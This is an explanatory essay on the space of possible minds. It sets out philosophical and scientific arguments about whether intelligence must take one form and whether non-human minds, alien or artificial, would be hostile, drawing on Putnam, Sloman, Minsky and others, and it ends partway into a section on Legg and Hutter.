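# Must intelligence take one form, and would non-human minds be hostile?

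## The two questions and what their terms mean

The study of non-human minds covers animals, hypothetical beings on other planets, and machines. Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher, used the phrase "the space of possible minds" for every mind that has evolved, could have evolved, or could be built. People who write about these minds keep returning to two questions. Must anything intelligent resemble a human mind? And would minds unlike the human one by nature prey on, dominate or otherwise harm others, as humans often have?

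The University of Cambridge's *Humans. Dolphins. Crows. Chimps. Bonobos. Robots* describes an experiment that makes the first question concrete. The psychologist Nicola Clayton kept western scrub-jays, birds of the crow family, in three connected rooms for six days. Each evening she shut them into one of the two end rooms. They woke to breakfast in one and to nothing in the other, and for the rest of the day they could eat powdered food anywhere. On the last evening, after three nights in each room, the birds were given seeds and could hide them in trays in both end rooms. They hid food in the room without breakfast. They could not know where they would sleep, and Clayton concludes that they planned for the worse case.

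The other case is DQN, a computer program from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from scratch. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) recalls running it on Space Invaders. For hours the gunship moved aimlessly at the bottom of the screen, but DQN's play then improved and eventually became very good. DQN surpassed human level in many games.

The bird and the program each reached a goal by a route that nobody had laid down for it. That is roughly what Shanahan means by intelligence, the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, and he stresses variety. A digger wasp does not meet this definition. She digs a burrow, stocks it with caterpillars and lays her eggs, which looks like foresight, but she cannot adapt if an experimenter takes the caterpillars away. Not everyone likes a single definition of this kind. The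 philosopher Huw Price, in the same Cambridge article, doubts that intelligence is one type of thing and prefers to speak of skills or capabilities. The roboticist Fumiya Iida thinks that intelligence comes from the body and that a focus on the brain alone misses this.

### What "one form" could mean

Whether the jay, the program and a human player have the same kind of mind depends on what one compares.

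Material is the plainest sense. Jays and people think with nerve cells, while DQN runs on computer chips. A bird can share its material with people but differ in architecture, meaning how the parts fit together and how they learn. Human brains have a layered structure and crows' brains a clustered one, and humans and crows last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago. Clayton compares the two brains to a Mac and a PC, which do similar work on different operating systems.

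Concepts are the categories into which a mind sorts the world. Shanahan points out that a person playing Space Invaders thinks in terms of objects, movements and little rules about what follows what. He saw no such understanding in DQN, however well it played.

Minds can also differ in which tasks they do well. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described language models (AI systems that learn mostly from human text) as "spiky", meaning strong at some tasks and oddly weak at others, such as counting the letter r in "strawberry". He attributed this to a difference in selection. Evolution selects for all-round competence because an animal that fails at one vital task dies, while a model that miscounts letters faces no such penalty.

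A mind's goals are what it tries to achieve. The jay wants to eat in the morning. DQN's training pushed it towards a higher score. According to Karpathy, training pushes language models towards imitating human text, collecting rewards on set tasks and pleasing the average user.

A claim that intelligence must take one form can therefore be true in one of these senses and false in another, and evidence for it in one sense does not by itself support it in another. For example, proof that crows plan as people do would not show whether crows want what people want.

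### Kinds of harm

Hostility, in the strict sense, is a standing disposition to harm or subordinate others. Much harm has other sources, such as predation, which is killing for food and requires no anger. In H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians land in England and feed by injecting the blood of living people into their own veins. The narrator finds this repulsive, then remarks that human meat-eating would seem just as repulsive to "an intelligent rabbit".

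The Martians came because their own planet was cooling and they wanted a warmer one. That makes them rivals too, because both sides want something that only one can have. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), called this competition and listed it as one of three causes of quarrel in human nature. Another was "diffidence", his word for distrust. Skinner (2018), in *Hobbes on Civil Conversation*, explains that lack of trust leads people to anticipate assaults, and a frightened party may strike first without wanting anything the other side has.

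Hobbes's remaining cause, glory, makes people fight over signs of contempt. It loosely resembles a wish to dominate. But Hobbes puts mastery over other men's persons and cattle under competition, and he defends dominion as something a man may need for his own preservation. Someone who sees one creature subdue another still does not know whether the victor wanted power for its own sake or wanted safety, food or land.

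Indifference is different from hostility. In Wells's novel, an artilleryman says the invasion was never a war, any more than there is war between men and ants. The ants build their cities and live their lives until men want them out of the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early work on the safety of advanced AI, lists "uncaring" separately from "malevolent" and "hostile" as ways an artificial mind might turn out. Indifference need not injure anyone, but it becomes dangerous when the indifferent party is strong and someone weaker is in its way.

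Distinguishing these motives is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Abundant resources ease rivalry and assurances can calm fear, but neither would do much against a creature that wanted mastery as an end in itself. That is the only motive in the set that is hostile by definition; rivalry and fear become hostility only when they harden into a lasting disposition. The artilleryman plans to keep out of the Martians' way and pass for harmless vermin. That might work against an indifferent conqueror, but it is a poor plan against a hungry one. He partly recognizes this, since he also calls human beings "eatable ants".

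### How much "inherently" claims

Someone who calls non-human minds inherently hostile may mean that every possible mind is hostile, that most are hostile by default, or only that some are. *Mind design space is wide*, an article on the online AI safety reference Arbital, makes the same distinction between claims about every mind design, most designs and at least one.

Write H(m) for "mind m is hostile". The strongest claim is that H(m) holds for every m, and a single mind for which it fails is enough to refute it. The claim about most minds survives that discovery, because a majority allows exceptions. So does the claim about some minds. To refute that last one, somebody would have to show that no mind is hostile at all, and for minds in general the human record already rules this out. (For non-human minds it needs an example of its own.)

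Arbital adds a counting argument. If a mind design involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, there are at least 2^1,000,000,000 distinct designs. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one has some property has that many chances to be true. This is a good reason to be suspicious of sweeping claims, but the argument is weaker than it looks because the chances are not independent. There are infinitely many triangles in a plane, for example, yet the angles of every one add up to 180 degrees. Likewise, if intelligence entailed hostility, every intelligent design would be hostile, however many there were. Anyone who believes in that entailment has to argue for it, and anyone who denies it needs a counterexample or a flaw in that argument.

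A counterexample to the hostility claim would have to be an intelligent mind with no standing tendency to harm or subordinate others. Peaceful behavior for a time would not be enough, since a disposition can lie dormant. Because the claim concerns possible minds, the counterexample need not exist, but then someone has to show that it could, and describing it in a story does not show this.

Whether a claim about "most minds" is true depends on which minds it covers. These could be the minds that natural selection tends to produce, all the programs that a computer could run, or the AI systems that companies actually train. Hostility might be common in one of these groups and rare in another. "By default" adds the condition that nobody has taken steps to prevent hostility. Arbital suggests that even where an unwelcome property usually holds, a designer may be able to find an exception.

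### How the questions bear on each other

Humans are the best-known example of intelligent beings that commit violence. How much we can infer from them about other minds depends on how similar all minds must be.

The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens, who discovered Saturn's ring, set out this style of reasoning in *The Celestial Worlds Discover'd* (1698). He asked his readers to imagine a man who has watched the dissection of a dog and seen its heart, stomach, lungs and veins. He then asked whether that man could reasonably doubt that an ox or a hog has the same parts. Because the Earth is one planet among several, Huygens thought it fair to argue from what we see here to what we cannot see on the others.

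Predicting that aliens would wage war because humans do relies on the same inference. It is strong if other minds must closely resemble ours, and weaker the more they can differ. If they can differ widely, human kindness is as poor a guide to their behavior as human cruelty, so we can't conclude that an unfamiliar mind would be gentle either.

The kind of likeness is also important. Violence comes from motives, so likeness in goals matters most, and minds may share concepts without sharing goals. For example, gunners on opposite sides of a war use the same trigonometry. Huygens came close to making this point. He believed that justice must be the same on Jupiter as on Earth, but he was willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that the inhabitants' morality and passions differed somewhat from ours. Even then, he insisted, they would reason about magnitude and quantity exactly as we do.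 The orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is a modern and much more general version of this idea.

If goals do not come with intelligence, they presumably come from whatever process shaped the mind. The Evolving Thoughts blog post *Alienus a me puto* (2010) made this case after the physicist Stephen Hawking advised against contact with aliens. It argues that to judge how a species would treat us, we would first need to know its evolutionary history, close relatives and social behaviour. The same test gives a mixed result for humans. We are primates with a psychology of dominance and territory, but we also trade, which requires communication and compromise, and our helpless young tie us to families and cooperation.

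Karpathy makes a similar argument about machines. He traces animals' drives for power, status and dominance to natural selection, and notes that the process that produces language models is more commercial than biological. If so, human aggression is weaker evidence about a language model than about an animal that evolved in competition with its own kind. Commercial pressure could still produce harmful goals.

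### From planet-dwellers to machines

For most of history, people gave the minds they imagined human motives. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) begins with gods who dressed and behaved like their worshippers. He treats nearly the whole tradition as projection, the habit of attributing human motives to other minds without independent evidence. Speculation about inhabited planets revived after Copernicus, and in 1686 the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle published a popular book on the subject.

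Huygens thought that the Earth would have an undeserved advantage if no other planet had reasoning creatures who studied the stars. Astronomy, he reasoned, requires instruments, which take tools and geometry to make, and written records, which arise only in a society. Using tools requires hands or something that works as well, but he thought bodies could otherwise vary a good deal. He ridiculed the belief that a rational soul must have human shape, and considered creatures with their skeletons on the outside, like lobsters. Yet he admitted that just imagining a man with a very long neck and huge round eyes filled him with an aversion he could not explain.

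He was unsure whether the planet-dwellers had wars. They might live in perpetual peace, without anger or hatred, but he thought it more likely that they had our own mixture of war and peace, since he believed that danger and poverty had driven people to most of their inventions, including writing and navigation. He also supposed that each planet had a single ruling species, because several equally cunning ones would always be fighting for sovereignty. He based all of this on one observed planet, ours, and on a conviction that the Creator would not have favoured it.

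In 1877 the astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported lines on Mars, which he called channels. English translators called them "canals", and Percival Lowell mapped them as the irrigation works of an advanced civilization. The lines were an optical illusion, but the idea of intelligent Martians lasted, and Wells gave it its most famous form. His Martians are little more than heads with tentacles. They do not eat, sleep or mate, and the narrator suspects that a brain so far removed from a body would become a merely selfish intelligence.

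The Martians' conduct is much more familiar than their bodies. The narrator says that before we judge them, we should remember what European settlers did to the Tasmanians, whom he describes as wiped out within fifty years. (In fact, Aboriginal Tasmanians survived, and their descendants live today.) Wells based the Martians' bodies on speculation about evolution and their behaviour on the British Empire. The book shows where the expectation of conquest came from, though it is worthless as evidence about Martians.

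Later writers tried to imagine stranger aliens. In Stanisław Lem's *Solaris* (1961), the intelligence is an ocean that covers a planet. In Arkady and Boris Strugatsky's *Roadside Picnic* (1972), the visitors ignore humanity and leave their litter behind.

Artificial intelligence has since taken over much of the role. Djorgovski writes that it differs from biological intelligence in its principles, materials and architecture, and that it has stirred up the same fears: "AI is the new Martians." Karpathy calls language models humanity's "first contact" with a non-animal intelligence, but adds that they remain rooted in the human material they are trained on. Huygens and Wells had to invent human thoughts for their aliens, whereas developers train a language model on billions of thoughts that people have written down. When a model's output shows rivalry or menace, the training text is therefore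 one possible source, and it has to be ruled out before anyone attributes the behavior to intelligence itself.

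## The case that intelligence can take many forms

Philosophers have argued longer about whether minds must be made of the same material than about whether they must be alike in any other way. In the 1950s J. J. C. Smart and others proposed that sensations are brain processes. Under this mind-brain identity theory, pain is identical to some brain state, as water is identical to H2O. Just as all water is H2O, every creature in pain would have to be in that brain state. If the same held for hunger, memory and thought, any creature that shared our mental life would also have to share our kinds of brain state.

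### Putnam's octopus

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam replied in 1967 with a paper that he later reprinted as *The nature of mental states* (1975). He thought the identity theory was possible but unlikely. A person can know that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, yet temperature is the average kinetic energy of molecules. Pain could likewise turn out to be a brain state.

To win the argument, the identity theorist has to name a physical and chemical state that a creature's brain is in when, and only when, the creature feels pain. The brains of mammals, reptiles and octopuses (which Putnam was sure feel pain) must all be able to get into that state, and the brain of a creature that cannot feel pain must never get into it. This link between the state and pain would also have to hold, as a matter of natural law, for any extraterrestrial that can suffer.

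Identity theorists claimed that every psychological state is a brain state, so a single counterexample would refute the theory, and Putnam suggested hunger. If hunger is brain state B, then every hungry animal is in B. An octopus can be hungry, so if a hungry octopus's brain is in some other state, hunger is not B. The argument is valid, but whether the octopus's brain is in another state is an empirical question, and Putnam offered no recordings to settle it. He thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that at least one psychological state would correspond to different brain states in different animals.

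Putnam also gave the best evidence against his own view. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cells, and ended up with almost the same structure. Pain might likewise have evolved the same physical basis throughout the universe, though Putnam considered this an ambitious assumption. A defender of the identity theory could also define the physical state that is pain as "the human state or the octopus state". Putnam refused to take that seriously, because the same move would save any theory of this sort.

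Putnam's own proposal is a version of functionalism, which defines a mental state by what causes it, what behavior it tends to produce, and which other states follow it. He pictured an organism as a machine with a table that lists how likely each next state and each movement is, given the machine's present state and what its senses take in. A creature that feels pain would need something like a ranking of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors that signal damage to its body, and it would rank those signals very low. The table does not specify what the inner states are made of, and Putnam remarked that even a body with a soul, if there are such things, could fit it.

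Functionalism therefore allows the same mental state to occur in different materials, provided they are organized in the relevant way. Two creatures in pain, for example, must share whatever part of their functional organization makes a state pain. This supports the possibility of a silicon mind much more directly than that of a mind with alien concepts or goals.

Putnam's argument is about pain and hunger, so it has to extend to capacities such as memory and planning before it applies to intelligence. Philosophers use the term "multiple realizability" for the general thesis that different physical systems can produce ("realize") the same mental state or capacity. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives the example of memory, for which people use the hippocampus and bees use a very different structure, the mushroom bodies.

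### Whether it is the same hunger

Putnam observed that we would not call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to be trying to drink and stopped once it had drunk enough. Naturally, thirsty animals of every species behave somewhat alike, because we identify thirst by that behavior. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) criticized this loose way of identifying thirst, and they expanded the argument in a 1999 journal article of the same name.

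They object that Putnam's side describes minds in broad terms but brains in fine detail. Humans and octopuses both look for food when they need it, so described broadly, their hunger is the same. But they look for different food, in different ways and under different conditions. If we count these differences, the hunger differs along with the brain. We could ignore them, but then we should also ignore the corresponding details of the brain, and the brain states may match too. Either way, each kind of mental state goes with one kind of brain state, and the same mental state seems to occur in different kinds of brain because the comparison uses a different level of detail for each.

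Bechtel and Mundale also appeal to the way neuroscientists work. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann published a map of the brain's surface that is still in use. He drew on 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he judged to be the same across species. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, expecting the findings to apply to people. If each species processed vision in its own way, applying findings from one species to another should fail, but on the whole it works.

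However, monkeys and people inherited their brains from a common ancestor. Sungsu Kim argues in *Testing Multiple Realizability* that inherited similarities therefore can't show that a mental capacity requires one kind of brain. Two cousins with the same nose don't show that faces allow only one kind of nose. A proper test would compare the structures behind a capacity that evolved separately in two lineages, as flight did in birds and bats. Planning may have evolved separately in crows and apes, so comparing bird and mammal brains could provide such a test.

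Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, disputes the account of neuroscience. Brodmann drew the borders between brain areas by the types and arrangement of cells, not by mental function, so which functions an area serves remains an open question. Her example is Broca's area, where Paul Broca located speech production in the nineteenth century. Researchers now think that speech production is spread more widely and that the area also helps process musical syntax and search a visual scene. Figdor adds that neuroscientists have their own concept of multiple realization, called degeneracy, in which different structures can do the same job, both across species and within one brain.

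Levels of detail are also hard to match between mind and brain. Mental descriptions become more detailed in fairly clear steps, from vision to color vision to color vision with three types of receptor. *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on a philosophy blog, questions what the matching steps would be for the brain. Cells are smaller than brain areas, but it's not obvious that going from area to cell is the same kind of step as going from vision to color vision. Without a way to match the two scales, the advice to keep the levels equal is hard to follow.

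### Corkscrews, ferrets and silicon

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro tried to say exactly how much difference is enough. Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), set four conditions for two types of thing to be multiple realizers of one kind:

1. One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
2. Another classification puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
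4. The difference is more than the ordinary variation between individuals of a kind.

For example, a red corkscrew and a blue one fail the third condition, since color has nothing to do with pulling corks. Two waiter's corkscrews whose handles differ slightly in length fail the fourth. A waiter's corkscrew, which has a single hinged lever, and a corkscrew with two levers pass, because they remove the cork with different arrangements of parts.

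According to Polger and Shapiro in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, many of the famous cases fail because the two systems turn out not to be psychologically the same, or because they differ physically only in the way individuals do. One experiment seems to show some of both problems. Researchers rerouted the nerve signals from ferrets' eyes to the brain area that normally handles hearing, and the animals could apparently see with it. But they did worse than normal ferrets on several visual tests. The hearing area had also partly reorganized to resemble a normal visual area, and vision was better where the resemblance was closer.

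One ferret experiment does not settle every case. In a discussion with Polger and Shapiro, the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa suggested looking at changes that natural selection has prepared for. For example, the reflex that keeps our view steady when we move our heads must keep working as a child's head grows. Animals need that kind of constancy to survive, whereas no ferret's ancestors had their eyes wired to the brain's hearing areas. Polger and Shapiro answered that nobody has taken this sort of variation as a barrier to explaining the mind through the brain, so it does not amount to multiple realization. This makes the dispute partly about what the term means, as they conceded it might be.

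Memory is a harder case for *The Multiple Realization Book*, because sea slugs, mice and humans all have it despite their very different nervous systems. The book argues that "memory" covers several distinct capacities, each with its own physical basis. In a review, Levin (2016) finds this defensible where psychologists already recognize the differences. But someone who splits a capacity every time two brains differ can never discover that one capacity has two bases. Eight years after the book, Polger, who co-wrote it, wrote that memory is probably multiply realizable. He also reported that most philosophers of mind and of science still hold that psychology does not reduce to neuroscience.

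Some philosophers think science fiction already settles the question for machines, since we can imagine an android with thoughts like ours. Polger and Shapiro reply that fiction is not evidence, and that even if a machine did think as we do, we could not assume that its processing units differed from brains in a relevant way. Levin reasonably objects that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to brains, then "relevantly similar" has become so broad that these may be cases of multiple realization under another name.

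The two camps disagree less about material than they seem to. One would call a thinking computer the same kind of mind in a different material, while the other might say the material is similar in the relevant ways. Neither has shown that thought requires nerve cells. The critics Polger and Shapiro make a more useful point when they argue that the more complex a mental state is, the more its effects on behavior limit what could physically produce it. If so, there may be many ways to build something that seeks food and far fewer to build something that can plan a war or prove a theorem.

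### A space without a single border

The discussion so far concerns whether two creatures can share a mental state, but Aaron Sloman was more interested in how they differ. His 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" begins with differences we can already see between infants and adults, between chimpanzees and mice, and between computers of the same make that behave quite differently because they run different programs.

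Sloman rejected two common pictures of how minds vary. One is that a single sharp line separates things with minds from things without, and the only problem is where to draw it. He thought such disputes were fruitless because our everyday concept of a mind is too imprecise to fix a line. For example, when a fetus winces, some people see evidence of pain and others see a reflex. Observing more winces won't settle the matter while they disagree about what would count as evidence.

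Sloman argued that the space of possible minds has many discontinuities and is not a smooth slope from thermostats up to people. For example, a program either can or cannot carry out an instruction of the form "if this happens, do that", and an animal either stores some record of where it hid its food or doesn't. These discontinuities don't line up to form one border, because a system can have one such ability and lack another.

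He recommended listing what each system can do and then finding out what mechanisms make it possible, instead of drawing a border. For example, Clayton's scrub-jays could plan for breakfast, which DQN could not do, and DQN could learn many video games, which no jay has done. Asking which of them "really" has a mind adds little to such a list.

In the 1990s Sloman added to the space of possible designs a space of niches, which are sets of requirements a design might have to meet. A design is good or bad for a particular niche, usually with trade-offs between several requirements, and he saw no reason to expect one right architecture.

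Sloman's proposal is more a plan for research than an argument that intelligent minds vary widely. The large number of possible minds is weak evidence for such variety, which is also a problem for Arbital's counting argument. Metal can be put together in countless ways, but airliners from rival manufacturers look much the same because only a few designs fly well.

Shanahan took up Sloman's phrase and applied the same approach to consciousness. In people, awareness of the surroundings comes with emotion and the capacity to suffer, so we tend to treat them as inseparable. He suggests that an AI might have only some of these traits. If a system plainly understood the world around it, we might want to call it conscious of its surroundings while denying that it feels any emotion or can suffer. In a 2016 essay he also placed minds on a chart with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness.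 The chart leaves room for beings that are highly conscious but very unlike us, and for others that act like people but have little or no consciousness.

Shanahan presents these as possibilities and does not claim to have found an example of each. But they separate features that people usually combine when they expect aliens to be hostile. A mind that understood its surroundings but had no emotions could not attack out of anger or fear, though it could still do harm for other reasons.

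### Why no learner is best at everything

The no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about machine learning that David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seems to offer a more general argument. According to the theorem, a learner that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, suppose there are three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each is either safe to eat (yes) or not (no). A learner has tried A and found it safe, and must now guess about B and C, which it has never seen. There are four possible truths about B and C: yes and yes, yes and no, no and yes, and no and no. The table gives the number of correct guesses for every strategy under each possible truth.

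| Guess for B and C | Truth: yes, yes | Truth: yes, no | Truth: no, yes | Truth: no, no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Every row averages one right out of two. A learner that expects the other mushrooms to resemble A does as well as one that expects the opposite or one that tosses a coin. This is because B is safe in exactly half of the possible truths, so any guess about B is right half the time, and the same goes for C. With N unseen cases there are 2^N possible truths, and every learner averages N/2 correct answers across them.

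The equal averages do not show that general intelligence is impossible, or that there are only different minds that suit different problems. They are equal only if all four truths are equally likely, which is a strange thing to suppose. In a world like that, a creature could infer nothing about what it had not seen from what it had. After eating a thousand safe mushrooms, it would have no more reason to expect the next one to be safe. Learning would be useless, and it is hard to see why evolution would have produced a brain that learns.

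If the three mushrooms are related, the odds could instead be 70 percent that B and C are both safe, given that A is, and 10 percent for each of the other three possibilities. The learner that guesses "yes, yes" would then average 1.6 correct answers out of two (2 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1), while the learner that guesses "no, no" would average 0.4. The first strategy is better because its assumption fits the world.

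The real world has regularities of this sort everywhere, and alien minds would presumably live under the same physics as we do. So the theorem does not rule out a single learning method that works best across all real situations. But it does show that any successful learner relies on some assumption about how what it has observed relates to what it has not. How far minds can differ therefore depends on whether one set of assumptions works well everywhere or different assumptions work better in different environments.

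### Intelligence pluralism

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) describe two views of intelligence that they think researchers hold, often without stating them. Intelligence realism treats intelligence as a single universal capacity on which any two systems can be compared. An example is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formula, which adds up an agent's success over all environments. Intelligence pluralism holds that there are many kinds of intelligent process with no common measure, and that each makes sense only in the setting where it developed. Pluralists therefore think it is a mistake to rank different creatures by "intelligence".

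Pluralists' main example is the desert ant, which lives in terrain with hardly any features. It finds its way home by path integration, which means keeping track of how far and in what direction it has walked. An ant that has gone 30 meters east and then 40 meters north can head directly back to its nest, which is 50 meters away, roughly to the south-west. In a forest, with obstacles everywhere and plenty of trees to recognize, this method would do badly and an animal that remembered landmarks would do much better. Since each method is best in its own setting, pluralists conclude that there is no universal best, or that "best" always means best for some setting.

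Realists have an answer. Ants and people both face the problem of getting home without perfect information, and they solve it by different means. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a label that human observers put on the ant's behavior, and that an ant in a desert and a person in a city are not working on the same problem at all. (Oldenburg and colleagues blur the example here by having the ants follow chemical gradients, which is a different method from path integration.)

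The realists seem to have the stronger argument here. Sailors out of sight of land used to estimate their position from speed, heading and time, a method called dead reckoning. The ant's calculation is nearly the same, so it would be odd to say that the two have no problem in common. But the pluralist can concede this and keep the more important claim. A brain that carried every method of navigation and always chose the right one would beat the ant's in most places, but it would also be bigger and need more food. Given an ant's limited size and food supply, the narrow solution may be the best available. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realists can accept this too, since they allow that different systems may be optimal under different resource limits.

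Pluralists return to the octopus because much of its nervous processing happens in its arms, which work partly on their own. They ask whether a realist would measure the intelligence of the central brain, one arm, or the whole animal in its environment. A realist can answer that a single process may be spread over several places, as a computation can run on several machines. That is a fair reply about where intelligence is located, but it leaves open whether an animal organized like this would divide the world into the same categories as we do.

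The same disagreement affects how people interpret the results of AI systems. When a language model answers sums correctly, realists say that it is doing arithmetic, as a person does. Pluralists say that the model's process and the person's may have nothing in common except the answers they produce. Putnam was willing to infer a shared state from shared behavior, whereas pluralists first want to know how the behavior was produced.

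Oldenburg and colleagues describe a problem with pluralism. If intelligence is whatever lets a creature succeed in its own surroundings, then every species that has survived is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes one species from another. We also could not compare intelligence across species, because a fair assessment of an ant would have to take into account its own body and desert, and we would end up comparing the ant with itself.

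One way to keep "intelligence" from applying to every creature that survives well is to require, as Shanahan does, that the creature handle a variety of situations. The digger wasp survives very well but does not meet this requirement. The definition still concedes something to the realist, because the range of situations a creature can handle is at least a rough common scale. There are also intermediate positions. A researcher may believe that one universal capacity exists and still test each ability separately because nobody yet knows how to measure the whole.

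Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists could drop the word "intelligence" and ask about other properties instead, such as how efficient a creature is in its environment, how inventive it is compared with others, and how dangerous it is to them. All of these depend on which other creatures are around. A jaguar is dangerous to a capybara but not to a whale, and how clever it is doesn't determine either.

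## The case that intelligence tends towards one form

Marvin Minsky, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that we would be able to talk to aliens if they wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. If the pluralists are right, an intelligent alien might instead have too little in common with us to hold a conversation.

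Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, such as those a species must solve to build spaceships. He thought its speed set it apart. He estimated that evolution took a trillion bird-years to discover flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. An oriole building its nest does not qualify as intelligent, for much the same reason as the digger wasp, because its inherited machinery can't cope with new kinds of problem.

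### Why aliens would need objects, causes and goals

Minsky called his first argument "economics". Every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, wherever it lives. To manage them, it has to represent its situation, and Minsky thought every intelligence would end up with symbols for objects, causes and goals.

He used arithmetic to argue for dividing the world into objects. A scene with 50 features has 2^50, or about a quadrillion, subsets of features. A creature that stored each scene whole would practically never meet the same one again, so it could learn nothing from experience. If it instead divided scenes into things that recur, such as a river or a bear, it could use what it learned last time.

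Thinking in terms of causes helps for a similar reason. When many small influences combine, the number of combinations grows exponentially and prediction becomes hopeless. A creature does better if it can find a few features that largely determine the outcome, especially ones it can act on. Goals let it organize its time. Here Minsky relied on the General Problem Solver, a theory Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed in the late 1950s, in which a system makes progress by replacing a difficult problem with easier ones. He admitted that he could not prove every intelligent alien would work this way, but he knew of no other idea as powerful.

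In part of the essay, Minsky debates an imaginary critic, who suggests that aliens might take in whole scenes at once, without dividing them into objects. Minsky answered that this would have drawbacks. A memory that worked like a hologram would be good at detecting whether one picture contains a copy of another, but very bad at detecting whether a picture contains two parts that stand in a certain relation, because it could not easily access the parts separately. Brains also use energy, and a mind that handles one part at a time can save some by using the same machinery for each.

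People can also treat a finished thought as a single object inside the next thought, as in "she doubts that he knows that the bridge is out". Minsky believed that aliens without this ability could have excellent skills but no general intelligence.

The economics argument makes a good case that any learner needs some way to carry knowledge from one situation to another. It is less convincing about symbols. Language models can discuss objects, causes and goals, yet they store what they have learned in billions of numbers that no programmer wrote as symbols for anything. Minsky may therefore have been right that minds converge on certain concepts, even if they do not converge on one architecture. (The Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks come to represent the world in similar ways, is a recent version of the same hope.)

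### A few thousand small machines

Minsky used his other argument, "sparseness", to explain why different searches would find the same ideas. He based it partly on an experiment with Turing machines, which are very simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each combination of its internal state and the symbol in front of it, a rule fixes what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

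With the help of his student Daniel Bobrow, Minsky set out to explore all possible machines of this kind, starting with the smallest. They got through the first few thousand. Some of the machines stopped, many erased their input, and most soon got stuck repeating the same steps. A few did something interesting, and all of those counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer.

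Minsky inferred that any mind that tries simple processes first will find ordinary counting early. Other ways to count may exist, but he thought even the simplest of them would be so much more complicated that no brain would find it first.

Minsky also tried to show how little room there is for a slightly different arithmetic. If we leave out the number 4 and say that 2 plus 2 is 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once we have made all the other numbers consistent with this, we have only given the old numbers new names. If we instead say that 139 and 145 are the same number, then 6 must be zero and 4 plus 5 must be 3, which makes the system useless for counting objects. As a schoolboy, Minsky spent days looking for a version of arithmetic with a third sign besides plus and minus, and found none.

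His explanation was that short sets of rules are scarce. For example, there are only 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, so at most 1,024 sets of rules can be written in ten digits. Each set may have endless consequences. If we change those consequences slightly, usually no equally short set of rules will produce the changed version.

This is a good explanation of why arithmetic is so rigid, but the survey of machines is thin evidence for anything broader. In Wolfram Science's *History of Turing machines*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram writes that Minsky and others studied all the machines with two states and two symbols around 1961, which is probably the survey in the essay. Each machine has four combinations of state and symbol, with eight possible instructions for each, so there are 8^4, or 4,096, such machines. Wolfram adds that Minsky and the others did not look at enough machines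 to find complex behavior.

If they had allowed just one more symbol, their search would have included a machine far more capable than the ones that all count alike. With three symbols there are six combinations and twelve possible instructions for each, which makes 12^6, or about three million, machines. Calude (2011) credits a mathematician named Smith with proving that one of these is universal in a weak sense, meaning that it can carry out any computation if someone prepares its tape suitably.

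Wolfram draws nearly the opposite conclusion from his own study of simple programs. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, he claims that almost any program whose behavior isn't obviously simple can be as sophisticated as any other. He also considers physical processes to be computations, and concludes that the swirling patterns in a planet's atmosphere are as sophisticated as human thought. On this view, alien intelligence is all around us, and most of it is nothing like ours.

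Wolfram uses the word "intelligence" very broadly here, since a storm isn't trying to solve a problem. Minsky's critic also raised storms and streams, and Minsky replied that if we can't say how their intelligence resembles ours, it makes no sense to use the same word. Wolfram's work still weakens the inference from Turing machines to minds. If complicated behavior is common among fairly small programs, two searches that both begin with counting could soon diverge.

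Evolution also works by modifying existing nervous systems, not by trying out Turing machines in order of size, and what is simple to build from nerve cells may be complicated to write as rules for a tape. Minsky similarly noticed that people find it easy to stand on two feet because they have complex machinery for it, and he thought this ability might astonish some aliens.

He called his arguments "very weak" at the outset, and he expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all sorts of ways. He also thought the arguments might apply only to the early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. We might be unable to understand what more advanced aliens cared about.

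Even if Minsky was right about the early stages, he predicted mostly that aliens would share our concepts. An alien with the concept of a goal could use it to plan a hospital or a siege. He came closest to predicting motives when he listed self-awareness among the ingredients of intelligence, arguing that a problem-solver has to provide for its own welfare. That would give aliens a reason to look after themselves, but it doesn't settle how they would treat anyone else.

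### One scale for every agent

Minsky declined to define intelligence precisely. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to define it with an equation that would apply to any agent, meaning anything that acts on its surroundings and responds to them. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at a definition much like Shanahan's, which stresses reaching goals in many environments.

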